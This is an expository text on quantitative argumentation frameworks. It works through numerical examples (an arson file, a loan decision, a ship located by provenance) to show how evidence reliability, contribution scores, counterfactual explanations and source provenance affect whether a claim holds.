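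## How does the reliability of evidence enter the calculation?

The model so far treats each item of evidence as either in the file or not, so an anonymous note disables an electrician's signed report as completely as sworn testimony would. Graded models give each argument a number and pass these numbers along the graph's links. A user who half-trusts the note can enter that level of trust and see how much further it could fall before the claim no longer held.

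Most of this research uses the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, define a QBAF as a set of four things:

*Q* = ⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, *τ*⟩

*A* is a finite set of arguments. *R*⁻ lists which arguments attack which, *R*⁺ lists which support which, and no pair can appear in both. The function *τ* gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its weight before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A semantics then computes each argument's final strength *σ*, which includes their effect.

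Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, describe the base score as the initial credence in an argument, or its importance. These can differ, since a laboratory report may be beyond doubt but have little bearing on how a fire started. One way to represent both is to weight the links as well. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes an edge-weighted version in which each attack or support has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength that passes along it. The score of an argument can then stand for reliability and the weight of a link for relevance. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, study how a user could contest a result by changing the link weights.

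The plain version gives each argument one number, which is not defined as a probability. The number may come from an investigator's judgement, a source's track record or a language model.

### The DF-QuAD formulas

A common semantics for QBAFs is DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debates, which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016). It first combines the attackers of an argument *a* into one number and the supporters into another:

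att(*a*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *σ*(*b*)), over all attackers *b* of *a*

sup(*a*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *σ*(*c*)), over all supporters *c* of *a*

If *a* has no attackers, att(*a*) is 0, and likewise for supporters. The difference between the two numbers then moves the base score down or up:

*σ*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) − *τ*(*a*) × (att(*a*) − sup(*a*)), if att(*a*) ≥ sup(*a*)

*σ*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) + (1 − *τ*(*a*)) × (sup(*a*) − att(*a*)), if sup(*a*) > att(*a*)

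In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni build the first step from a rule that combines two values into *v*₁ + *v*₂ − *v*₁*v*₂. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, because the second adds half of the 0.5 that remains between the first and 1. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, so the rule treats every attacker as separate evidence even if one has copied another.

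In the second step, the stronger side moves the base score part of the way to 0 or to 1. For instance, if the attackers outweigh the supporters by 0.2, the argument loses a fifth of its base score. In a graph without cycles, the calculation needs only one pass. It starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores, and works forward to the claim.

### The arson file with scores

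To score the three-item arson file, we give the claim of arson a starting score of 0.5. The laboratory report supports the claim and the electrician's report attacks it, so the two reports no longer attack each other. The anonymous note attacks the electrician's report.

| Argument | Role | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous note | Attacks the electrician's report | 0.3 | 0.3 |
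| Electrician's report | Attacks the claim | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Laboratory report | Supports the claim | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arson | Claim | 0.5 | 0.5725 |

The note reduces the electrician's 0.65 by 30%, to 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The laboratory report is stronger by 0.145, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.145 = 0.5725. If we say that the claim stands when its final strength is above 0.5, we can run the removal test as before.

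| Item removed | Electrician's final strength | Claim | Change in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.5725 | |
| Anonymous note | 0.65 | 0.475 | −0.0975 |
| Laboratory report | 0.455 | 0.2725 | −0.3 |
| Electrician's report | | 0.8 | +0.2275 |

The note is the least reliable item in the file, and removing it has only a third of the effect of removing the laboratory report. It is still decisive because the claim is only 0.0725 above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.45, the claim would hold without the note, so whether an item is decisive depends on the threshold chosen.

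Scores can also change which items are decisive. Suppose we add the neighbour's statement to the file as a second supporter of the claim, with a base score of 0.4. The two supporters combine to 0.76, and the claim rises to 0.6525.

| Items removed | Claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6525 |
| Anonymous note | 0.555 |
| Neighbour's statement | 0.5725 |
| Laboratory report | 0.4725 |
| Anonymous note and neighbour's statement | 0.475 |

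With reliability scores, the decisive sets are the laboratory report alone, and the note together with the neighbour's statement. Without scores, they were the note alone, and the laboratory report together with the neighbour's statement. Two arguments for arson now count for more than one, so they outweigh the electrician's report even if the note is removed. But the neighbour's statement is no longer enough to sustain the claim without the laboratory report, because its score of 0.4 is below the electrician's report's remaining strength of 0.455.

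### How far can a score fall?

A user may well doubt that the anonymous note deserves exactly 0.3. To find out how much this matters, we return to the three-item file and write *n* for the note's score. The claim's final strength is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.65 × (1 − *n*))

It reaches 0.5 when 0.65 × (1 − *n*) equals 0.6, which gives *n* = 1/13, or about 0.077. The claim stands at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the user only has to decide whether the note deserves more than 0.077. The same calculation gives a tipping point for each of the other items.

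| Item | Score | Tipping point | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report | 0.6 | 0.455 | −0.145 |
| Electrician's report | 0.65 | 0.857 | +0.207 |
| Anonymous note | 0.3 | 0.077 | −0.223 |

The laboratory report has the smallest margin and the note has the largest. A user with mild doubts about all the evidence should check the laboratory report most carefully, even though the note is the surprising weak point in the removal test.

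These margins apply to one change at a time. The claim still holds if either the laboratory report drops to 0.52 or the note drops to 0.2. If both drop, the electrician's report ends at 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, equal to the laboratory report, and the claim falls to 0.5.

Lowering a supporter's score weakens its support but never turns it into an attack. If the laboratory report were the only item in the file, a score of 0 would return the claim to its starting point of 0.5. DF-QuAD is therefore consistent with the principle that general distrust of a source is not evidence for the opposite of what it reported.

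An item of evidence can have more than one tipping point if it supports arguments both for and against the claim. Kampik and colleagues give an example in which an argument *e* supports three others, one that supports the claim and two that attack it. The three have base scores of 0, so all their strength comes from *e*. If *x* is the score of *e* and the claim starts at 0.5, the claim's final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (*x* − *x*²). This score falls from 0.5 to 0.375 as *x* rises from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 0.5 as *x* rises to 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the claim would fail only when *x* is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so a program that tested only 0 and 1 would miss the failure.

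### Why a score of zero is not deletion

Setting the note's score to 0 gives the claim a strength of 0.475, the same as deleting the note. The results match because nothing supports the note. They can differ for an argument that has supporters, as in Yin and colleagues' bank loan example.

The claim that the bank should approve the loan starts at 0.5, and the bank approves the loan if the claim ends at 0.5 or more. The applicant's high salary (0.3) supports the claim, but a high risk of layoffs (0.7) attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score (0.6) attacks the claim, and many late payments (0.4) support the credit argument. The salary argument ends at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the credit argument at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The claim ends at 0.165, so the bank rejects the application.

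Now suppose that the applicant disputes the credit score. If the bank sets that argument's base score to 0, the second DF-QuAD formula still raises the argument's strength to 0.4, because the late payments support it. The claim ends at 0.345, and the bank still says no. If the bank deletes the argument instead, the late payments have nothing left to support, so the claim ends at 0.545 and the bank says yes.

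Whether to delete the argument or set its base score to 0 depends on the applicant's complaint. If the credit agency has confused two people with the same name, the whole argument should be deleted. If the agency's formula is unreliable but the late payments are real, a base score of 0 is closer to right, because the payments are still a reason to think that the applicant is a poor risk. If a system lets users adjust an argument's reliability but not delete it, they can express only the second complaint. The problem does not arise under some other semantics, such as the Euler-based one, where an argument with a base score of 0 stays at 0 whatever supports it.

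### How much does each item contribute?

People often want a ranking of the evidence as well as a list of decisive items. A contribution score measures how much one argument affects the final strength of another. Kampik and colleagues compare four ways to compute it, and the arson file can illustrate them.

| Contribution to the claim of arson | Laboratory report | Electrician's report | Anonymous note |
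|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | +0.3 | −0.2275 | +0.0975 |
| Intrinsic removal | +0.3 | −0.325 | +0.0975 |
| Shapley | +0.3 | −0.27625 | +0.04875 |
| Gradient | +0.5 | −0.35 | +0.325 |

The removal score is the claim's strength with the item minus its strength without it. Intrinsic removal first cuts the links that lead into the item, so the score measures the item's effect when nothing else strengthens or weakens it. The electrician's report scores −0.325 on this measure because the note no longer weakens it.

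The Shapley score comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. It imagines the arguments joining the graph one by one and averages what each adds over all the orders in which they could join. For a claim *a*, an item *x* and *m* arguments other than the claim, the formula is

*φ*(*x*) = ∑ [ |*X*|! (*m* − |*X*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ *σ*(*a*) with *X* and *x* − *σ*(*a*) with *X* only ]

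where the sum runs over all sets *X* of arguments that contain neither *a* nor *x*. The note adds nothing if it joins before the electrician's report, because it has nothing to attack, and 0.0975 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the note scores 0.04875.

The gradient score is the rate at which the claim's strength changes when the item's base score changes slightly. By this measure, a small change to the note's score would affect the claim's strength almost as much as the same change to the electrician's.

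Kampik and colleagues prove that each of the four approaches except intrinsic removal has a guarantee that the others lack. Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the claim's final strength and its base score, which here is 0.0725. Removal scores always match the effect of a deletion, and gradient scores always match the effect of a small change. These guarantees can conflict. In the example of the argument that feeds both sides, the claim's strength is 0.38 when *e* has a score of 0.6. Deleting *e* would raise the claim's strength to 0.5, so the removal score is negative, but slightly raising the score of *e* would also strengthen the claim, so the gradient score is positive.

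Someone who wants to know whether a claim depends on an item needs the removal score, not the Shapley score. The arson claim is 0.0725 above the threshold, and the note's Shapley score is only 0.04875. A user who compared these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the claim would stay above the threshold without the note.

Removal scores can miss the effect of redundant evidence, as single-item tests did in the unweighted model. If two arguments of strength 1 attack a claim that starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0 whether one or both attackers are present. Each attacker therefore has a removal score of 0, although its Shapley score is −0.25.

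*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring sets of arguments. A set's removal score is the claim's strength with the set minus its strength without it, so the pair of attackers scores −0.5. The paper also extends the Shapley score so that a group, such as all of one party's arguments, counts as a single player.

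The score of a set of arguments cannot always be predicted from the scores of its members. In one example graph, removing either of two arguments raises the claim's strength, but removing both lowers it. Neither the removal scores nor the Shapley scores rule this out. An investigator who wants to know whether deleting two items that seem to count against a claim would strengthen it therefore has to compute the effect of deleting them together.

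### Which of several changes reversed the verdict?

An answer may no longer hold after the case file is updated. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, explain why an update reverses the ranking of two arguments by strength. We can apply their definitions to a single claim by treating the threshold as a rival argument with a fixed strength of 0.5.

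Suppose that yesterday's file held only the laboratory report, scored at 0.6, and the electrician's report, scored at 0.65, which gave the claim of arson a score of 0.475. Overnight, the anonymous note arrived with a score of 0.3, a second test raised the laboratory report to 0.7, and photographs raised the electrician's report to 0.75. The claim's score is now 0.5875. To explain the reversal, we compute the claim's score under every combination of the three changes.

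| Changes made | Claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.475 |
| Note | 0.5725 |
| Laboratory | 0.525 |
| Electrician | 0.425 |
| Note and laboratory | 0.6225 |
| Note and electrician | 0.5375 |
| Laboratory and electrician | 0.475 |
| All three | 0.5875 |

A set of changes is a sufficient explanation if those changes alone would have reversed the verdict. The arrival of the note and the second laboratory test are each sufficient. A sufficient explanation is also counterfactual if undoing it, while keeping all the other changes, would restore the old verdict. The note is counterfactual because the claim would return to 0.475 without it, but the second laboratory test is not, because the claim would still be at 0.5375 without it.

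A necessary explanation is a set of changes, at least one of which had to happen for the verdict to reverse. Here the set is the note and the second test. Either one alone could have reversed the verdict, but with neither, the claim would have stayed below 0.5.

The word "because" covers all three relations. "The verdict changed because of the second test" can mean that the second test would have been enough to change the verdict, which is true, or that the verdict would have stayed the same without it, which is false. Removing evidence from today's file tests only the second meaning. *Explaining Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, an earlier version of this work by Kampik and Čyras, defined sufficient and counterfactual explanations but not necessary ones.

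### What scores would have produced a different verdict?

A rejected loan applicant is likely to ask what would have to change for the bank to say yes. Yin and colleagues answer with a counterfactual explanation, a new set of base scores on the same graph that gives the claim a desired strength. They distinguish three versions of the problem. The strong version requires the claim to hit the desired strength exactly. The approximate version allows it to overshoot by up to a fixed amount *δ*. The weak version requires only that it reach or cross the desired strength, which is enough for a yes-or-no decision.

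For common semantics and graphs without cycles, the strong version always has a trivial solution: set the claim's own base score to the desired strength and every other base score to 0. This ignores the evidence, so it explains nothing. Yin and colleagues therefore look for scores close to the original ones. In the loan example, the trivial solution changes the scores by 2.0 in total. Lowering the base scores of the late payments to 0 and the credit argument to 0.09 also brings the claim's strength to 0.5, with a total change of 0.91. Raising the salary argument's base score could not secure the loan by itself. Even with a base score of 1, the risk of layoffs would reduce the argument's strength to 0.3, below the credit argument's 0.76.

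Their algorithm, CE-QArg, works in small steps:

1. For each argument, follow the paths to the claim and count the attacks on them. If every path has an even number of attacks, raising the argument's score helps the claim. If every path has an odd number, raising it hurts the claim.
2. If some paths are even and others odd, make a small trial change to the score and see which way the claim moves. Repeat this trial in every round, since the direction can reverse.
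3. Change all the scores at once in the direction required, with larger steps for arguments closer to the claim. An argument two links away moves half as fast as one that is directly linked.
4. Recompute the claim, and stop when it reaches the desired strength.

We can apply this to the arson file with a target strength of 0.5 or less for the claim, steps of 0.01 and the claim's own base score held fixed. After eight steps, the laboratory report has fallen to 0.52, the electrician's report has risen to 0.73, the note has fallen to 0.26, and the claim is at about 0.49. These changes add up to 0.20, more than the 0.145 required if only the laboratory report changes. But by the other measure that Yin and colleagues use, the square root of the summed squares, the spread-out change is smaller, at 0.12. Whether the smallest change is to doubt one report or to doubt all the evidence slightly therefore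 depends on the measure.

Yin and colleagues tested CE-QArg on random graphs with the quadratic energy semantics, an alternative to DF-QuAD. The method found a valid answer every time. On trees seven levels deep, its changes to the scores totalled 4.33 on average, compared with 16.52 for a baseline that retried every argument's direction in each round and didn't prioritize nearby arguments. Trees with 21,845 arguments took 36 seconds. The experiments show that the search is feasible, but they don't show whether its answers are useful to an applicant, because none of the graphs came from a real case.

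CE-QArg may change the base score of the claim itself as well as those of the evidence, and it gives the claim's score the largest steps. In the arson file, lowering the claim's base score from 0.5 to about 0.415 would bring the claim down to the threshold, which is a smaller change than any item of evidence would need. It may be true that the decision would have been different if arson had seemed less likely to begin with, but this doesn't help a user who wants to know which document to check.

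### Which changes are open to us?

Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, let the user choose which arguments' base scores may change and how some arguments should rank by final strength. A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores, for the permitted arguments only, that produces this ranking. It is optimal if no other explanation has a smaller sum of changes. Kampik and colleagues show that the strong counterfactual problem is a special case, in which an extra argument with no links marks the desired strength.

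With this restriction, the explanation in the arson file concerns evidence. If only the note's score may change, the smallest change that brings the claim down to a marker at 0.5 is lowering the note's score to 1/13.

There may be no answer at all. If the user wants the claim of arson to reach 0.9 and permits changes only to the note, no score will do, because even a note with a score of 1 can do no more than eliminate the electrician's report, which leaves the claim at 0.8. Kampik and colleagues prove some general results of this kind:

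- No explanation exists if two arguments must change places and none of the permitted arguments has a path to either of them.
- Under DF-QuAD and similar semantics, none exists if the two arguments have exactly the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores may not change.
- An explanation does exist if all the arguments in the ranking have adjustable scores and nothing attacks or supports them.

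Finding that no explanation exists can be informative. If no permitted change to a disputed report's score would reverse the verdict, the parties can stop arguing about how reliable the report is.

For other cases, Kampik and colleagues use gradient descent. The program measures how badly the current ranking violates the desired one, estimates how each score it is permitted to change affects this, adjusts those scores and repeats, up to 100 times. They tested it with DF-QuAD on random layered graphs, 100 for each of four shapes. In these graphs, every argument attacks or supports every argument in the next layer. The table shows how often the program reached the desired ranking of the last layer.

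| Arguments per layer | All scores adjustable | Only middle layers | Only first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 100% | 87% | 3% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 99% | 24% | 0% |

Only the last column bears on evidence. Documents and testimony sit in the first layer of such a graph because nothing in the graph supports or attacks them, and the later layers hold inferences. When the program could change only the first layer, it succeeded in 3 graphs out of 400. Kampik and colleagues suggest that there may have been no solution, that the search may have been too short, or that it may have got stuck where every small change made the result worse. The test was also harder than most real questions. It required a complete ranking of three or eight conclusions in a densely connected graph, whereas an investigator usually asks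 whether one claim crosses one threshold. Still, such a failed search does not establish that a claim is robust to doubts about its evidence.

### Why is one claim stronger than another?

When two claims compete, an item that helps both equally doesn't explain why one won. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) scores each item by its effect on the gap between the two claims. It computes the item's removal, Shapley or gradient score for each claim and subtracts one from the other. In the paper's smallest example, a system classifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. The stripes explain why it is a zebra rather than a horse, and the diet explains why it is a zebra rather than a tiger.

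In the arson file, we can add accident as a second claim that starts at 0.5, with the electrician's report for it and the laboratory report against it. Accident ends at 0.4275, 0.145 below arson. Removing the note lowers arson to 0.475 and raises accident to 0.525. The two claims move by the same amount in opposite directions, so the note's contrastive removal score is 0.195, twice its score for arson alone. Removing the note changes the winner because this score is larger than the 0.145 gap.

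The contrast can reveal evidence that seems unimportant when the winning claim is considered alone. In a medical example, a graph recommends antiviral therapy over antibiotics for a patient with pneumonia. A raised white blood cell count barely affects the strength of the antiviral option, but it counts heavily against antivirals in the comparison because it favours antibiotics. A doctor who saw only the scores for the recommended treatment would miss the best reason to doubt it.

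Yin and colleagues also planted a bias in a classifier to see whether the method would reveal it. They took a dataset of criminal defendants rated as low, medium or high risk, and raised the ratings of about 70% of the African-American defendants rated low or medium. They trained a small neural network on the altered data and represented it as a QBAF, with neurons as arguments and connections as attacks or supports. The network rated one African-American defendant as medium risk, and changing only the recorded race lowered the rating to low. Yet race had the smallest gradient score of the eight inputs in explaining why the rating was medium, and the largest only in explaining why it was medium rather than low.

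The same pattern held on average, though less sharply. In 141 correctly classified test cases, changing the race from African-American to Caucasian changed the rating from medium to low. Across these cases, race had an average importance rank of 5.16 among the eight inputs for the single rating and 2.62 for the contrast. Even the contrastive scores therefore usually placed another input above race, although changing race alone was enough to change the rating in every case. Removing or substituting that one input would have shown this directly.

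## What happens when a whole source is doubted?

People often have reason to doubt a source without knowing anything about the individual items that came from it. For example, a camera's clock may have been wrong, a translation program may confuse names, or an informant may be paid for each report. Such a doubt affects every item that the source supplied or the program processed. Searching for decisive sets item by item is inefficient in these cases. If one camera supplied twelve of the twenty items in a file, the search may have to work through more than 780,000 smaller sets before it removes those twelve together, even though the user has only one doubt. If the twenty items came from five sources, grouping them by source leaves only 31 combinations to test.

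Grouping items this way requires provenance, a record of which source, person or program produced each item and what it was derived from. Intelligence analysts have long needed such records, because a hostile government that controls one source can use it to plant many reports that agree with each other.

### Linchpins in intelligence analysis

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of Heuer's articles for CIA analysts from 1978 to 1986, describes an eight-step method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public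 statement on the question doesn't help, because he might say one thing and do the other. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents does help, because it is more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

In step six, an informal removal test, the analyst returns to the few items that drive the conclusion and considers what would follow if they were wrong or misleading. Heuer tells analysts to examine the sources of those items too, asking whether foreign authorities know about a source and could have manipulated what it supplied. He suggests going back to the original material instead of relying on someone else's interpretation, which is a way of doubting a processing step. He says analysts who follow the method often realize that their judgments rest on very few factors.

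US intelligence agencies now have rules along these lines. Under *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts should state any assumption that is the linchpin of an argument and explain how their judgments would be affected if it proved wrong. The office's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) requires a citation wherever a judgment depends on a source, preferably to the most original source available. It also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting".

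These rules let a reader trace a judgment back to its sources, but the reader can't tell what the judgment would have been without one of those sources unless the analyst has worked that out by hand.

### Recording what each statement rests on

A truth-maintenance system can do this automatically. It runs alongside a program that draws inferences. Whenever the program derives a statement, the system records a justification, which lists the statements used. Early systems from the 1970s marked each statement as believed or not believed, and had to revise the marks whenever an assumption changed. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

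De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment. A statement holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. The label of a statement is a list of environments that meets four conditions:

- The statement follows from every environment in the list.
- No environment in the list leads to a contradiction.
- Every other consistent environment in which the statement holds contains one from the list.
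- No environment in the list contains another.

In one of de Kleer's examples, the equation *x* + *y* = 1 holds under the assumptions {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and *x* = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is contradictory. The program infers *y* = 0 from the two equations, and the system finds the label of this new statement by joining each environment of the first equation to each environment of the second:

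{A, B} ∪ {A, C} = {A, B, C}

{A, B} ∪ {D, E} = {A, B, D, E}

{B, C, D} ∪ {A, C} = {A, B, C, D}

{B, C, D} ∪ {D, E} = {B, C, D, E}

The system drops the second result because it contains the contradictory set, and the third because it contains the first. The label is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

A removal test now needs no new inferences. If a user doubts some assumptions, the statement keeps its support exactly when at least one environment in its label contains none of them. Doubting A leaves the environment {B, C, D, E}, but doubting B or C leaves no environment. The decisive sets are B alone, C alone, A with D, and A with E.

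One assumption can justify many statements. For example, "this camera's clock is right" can support every item the camera supplied, so doubting the camera means crossing out every environment that includes this assumption.

A label records whether a statement has support, but not whether that support prevails over the opposition. In de Kleer's example, the five assumptions are jointly inconsistent because they include A, B and E. The label shows that *y* = 0 follows from a consistent subset of them, but not that this is the subset to keep. The test is therefore closer to credulous reasoning than to the cautious grounded semantics. Because it checks only for support, removing more assumptions can never restore a statement. In the arson file, removing the electrician's report as well as the note did restore the claim, and capturing that effect requires attacks.

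### A ship located by three routes

*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that uses labels of this kind to help analysts who rely on several programs at once. The tool stores provenance in PROV, a standard format that distinguishes entities (such as documents and assertions), activities (such as inferences) and agents (the people or programs responsible). When an analyst asks about an assertion, the tool retrieves everything that contributed to it, treats each activity as a justification and computes the environments.

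The tool then indexes the results by agent, source, class of source and class of operation. An analyst can therefore switch off a single document, or everything a certain kind of program has processed. The tool disables an element if each of its environments includes something the analyst has switched off.

Friedman and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a fictional exercise. The assertion is that a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, was at some point in the USA, and the tool displays three routes to it:

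1. The ship's transponder broadcasts its position, from which a program infers the country.
2. An article from a fictitious outlet, *Shipping News International*, mentions the ship. A named-entity recognition program, which picks out names in text, tags "Lady Ada" and "USA", and another program infers the ship's location from the pattern of the text.
3. A fictitious Twitter post goes through the same kinds of processing as the article.

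Friedman and colleagues first switch off self-reported data, because the ship itself supplies the transponder signal. The first route fails, but the assertion survives on the other two. When they also switch off named-entity recognition, the assertion fails. The table also shows the result of switching off named-entity recognition alone, which follows from the same structure.

| Switched off | Transponder route | Article route | Twitter route | Assertion |
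|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds | Supported |
| Self-reported data | Fails | Holds | Holds | Supported |
| Named-entity recognition | Holds | Fails | Fails | Supported |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unsupported |

Two of the three sources depend on the same processing step, so an error in that step could affect both.

Switching off named-entity recognition removes the names a program found in the article and the post, but a person could still read both texts and check whether they mention the *Lady Ada*. So if a claim fails only when the analyst disables a processing step, the obvious response is to repeat that step by other means. The analyst needs different evidence if the claim fails because a document is forged.

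Switching elements off also tests only whether a derivation remains. Analysts and programs can record counter-evidence in the tool, but the test does not weigh it against the remaining derivations. The assertion could still count as supported even if a reliable source said that the ship had never left the Mediterranean.

### Removing the weak document

An analyst can also rate an element instead of switching it off. In the example, a person gives the article a confidence of 0.1, which the tool passes forward. The outlet has a fairly high rating, but the article's low rating dominates the rest of that route. The assertion then has one route with high confidence, one with moderate and one with low. When Friedman and colleagues remove the article, the low-confidence route disappears and the assertion still holds.

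The removal can make the assertion look stronger or weaker, depending on how the tool combines the routes' scores. Users can choose the minimum, maximum or average. Suppose the three routes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The last row applies the DF-QuAD rule for combining supporters.

| Rule | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
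| DF-QuAD | 0.964 | 0.96 |

Taking the minimum score suits a step that needs all its inputs, because the step fails if any one of them is wrong. It makes little sense for alternative routes to the same assertion, because an unreliable report in favour of the assertion then counts against it. A weak supporting article would lower the assertion's score to 0.1, and deleting that article would raise it to 0.6. Averaging has the same fault to a lesser degree.

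Friedman and colleagues point out that if an assertion's sources are diverse, more sophisticated methods could give it more confidence than any of those sources has alone. Johansson (2024), in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, is warier of numbers in general and warns that putting one on every box in an argument map may mislead, depending on what the boxes contain. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency use such maps in training.

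### What if a program leaves something out of the log?

The tool assumes that every program logs its provenance soundly, completely and at the right level of detail. Friedman and colleagues call this assumption critical and say that if it fails, the results become unusable or, worse, misleading.

Suppose two ships are called *Lady Ada*, and the program that processed the Twitter post used transponder data to decide which one the post meant. If the program did not log this, an analyst who excluded self-reported data, including transponder data, would see the argument from the Twitter post survive when it should have failed. Missing dependencies make a claim look more robust than it is. If the log instead omits an alternative argument for the claim, the claim looks less robust than it is, because it seems to depend on the arguments that were logged.

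Friedman and colleagues conclude that an organisation should admit only programs that log their provenance properly. Newer systems that borrow from truth maintenance also depend on proper logging. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that records what each stored verdict is based on. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls, but only to the extent that the program that wrote the memory had recorded its reasons.

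The log is also limited because Friedman and colleagues treat each program's action as a single step. It can show that an assertion depends on a language-processing program, but not what happened inside the program.

### Arguing about a source in CISpaces

*Supporting Reasoning with Different Types of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Norman and colleagues, 2015) turns a doubt about a source into an argument, which other analysts can dispute. In its tool, CISpaces, analysts draw a map of statements joined by "Pro" and "Con" links. The tool translates the map into a simplified relative of ASPIC+ and computes its preferred extensions. It presents each extension as a hypothesis, colouring every statement as supported, unsupported or undecided.

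Analysts can label a Pro link with an argumentation scheme, which is a template for a common kind of defeasible argument. In the scheme for expert opinion, a source is an expert in some field and asserts something within that field, so the assertion is plausibly true. Each scheme comes with critical questions about its weak points, and each question corresponds to a kind of attack. Denying that the source is an expert in the right field undermines a premise, denying that the source is credible undercuts the inference, and arguing that the assertion is false rebuts the conclusion.

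When an analyst selects a critical question, the tool adds a negative answer to the map, such as "there is no evidence that the cause occurred", and connects it to the argument with a Con link. If nobody counters that answer, the conclusion may lose its support.

CISpaces has a separate scheme for provenance. It records the history of each statement in PROV, back to the primary sources. An analyst can then argue that certain people, activities or documents in this history are a reason to believe the statement. The scheme has four critical questions:

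- Is the statement consistent with other information?
- Does evidence support it?
- Does its history contain anything that should lead us not to believe it?
- Is anything missing from its history that would have to be there for it to be credible?

The last question is about missing evidence, a weakness that a removal test cannot reveal. For example, if nobody tested a water sample, there is no test result to remove.

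Toniolo and colleagues use the example of an illness among people and livestock in the fictional city of Kish. The cause could plausibly be waterborne bacteria or engineered bacteria that someone released into the water supply. The first explanation came from biologists who were studying airborne bacteria and had picked up information about water diseases incidentally. This provenance makes the explanation less credible, and Toniolo and colleagues say that the analyst may now conclude that engineered bacteria caused the outbreak.

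That conclusion goes further than the doubt justifies. The two explanations attack each other on the map, so weakening one leaves the other unopposed, but it adds no evidence that anyone engineered bacteria. Heuer's method guards against this mistake by distinguishing unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. He warns that analysts who reject a hypothesis merely because it is unproven stop looking for evidence that might support it.

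The Kish example also has a source that supports both sides. The analyst asks ten residents about their tap water. Six say it is clear, which counts against contamination. But the average temperature reported is about 21 degrees, above the analyst's limit of 20, which counts in favour of contamination. Both arguments assume that the residents are reliable, so an analyst who decides they aren't should give up both, including whichever one supports the analyst's own view.

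Under the provenance scheme, the analyst challenges one statement at a time. If a suspect laboratory had produced ten reports, the analyst would have to challenge each one, whereas with the index in Friedman and colleagues' tool, the analyst could exclude the laboratory in one step. CISpaces has the advantage of giving the reason for the doubt, so someone who knows the laboratory can reply.

### Carrying trust through to the conclusion

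Salvit, Li and colleagues, in *Employing Argumentation to Support Human Decision Making*, describe ArgTrust, a program based on a formal system that Simon Parsons, Elizabeth Sklar and others developed. It attaches trust to sources and works out what this implies for conclusions:

1. The user enters how much people in a network trust each other, from 0 to 1. If the user has no direct link to a source, the program infers a value from the links in between.
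2. Each statement from a source also has a belief level, which is how strongly the source believes it. In a sample file, the decision maker trusts a reconnaissance team at 0.95, and the team believes at 0.9 that enemy fighters are in the area. The program combines trust and belief to give the decision maker's own belief level.
3. The program builds the arguments for a claim, then the arguments that attack any part of those, and so on.
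4. Trust helps to settle which attacks succeed, and grounded semantics determines which conclusions to accept.

The main example is a mission to capture someone in a mountain village. Drone images appear to show campfires, which suggest enemy fighters are in the area and so the target is too. The mission should go ahead if it is safe, and the program assumes it is safe unless an argument shows otherwise. Paid informants say there are many fighters, which would make the mission unsafe. But the decision maker has little trust in the informants, so their argument does not defeat the argument for the mission.

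A reconnaissance team has also seen many vehicles in the village, which is evidence of many fighters. The informants support the same conclusion, but only the team's argument defeats the argument for the mission, because the decision maker trusts the team highly.

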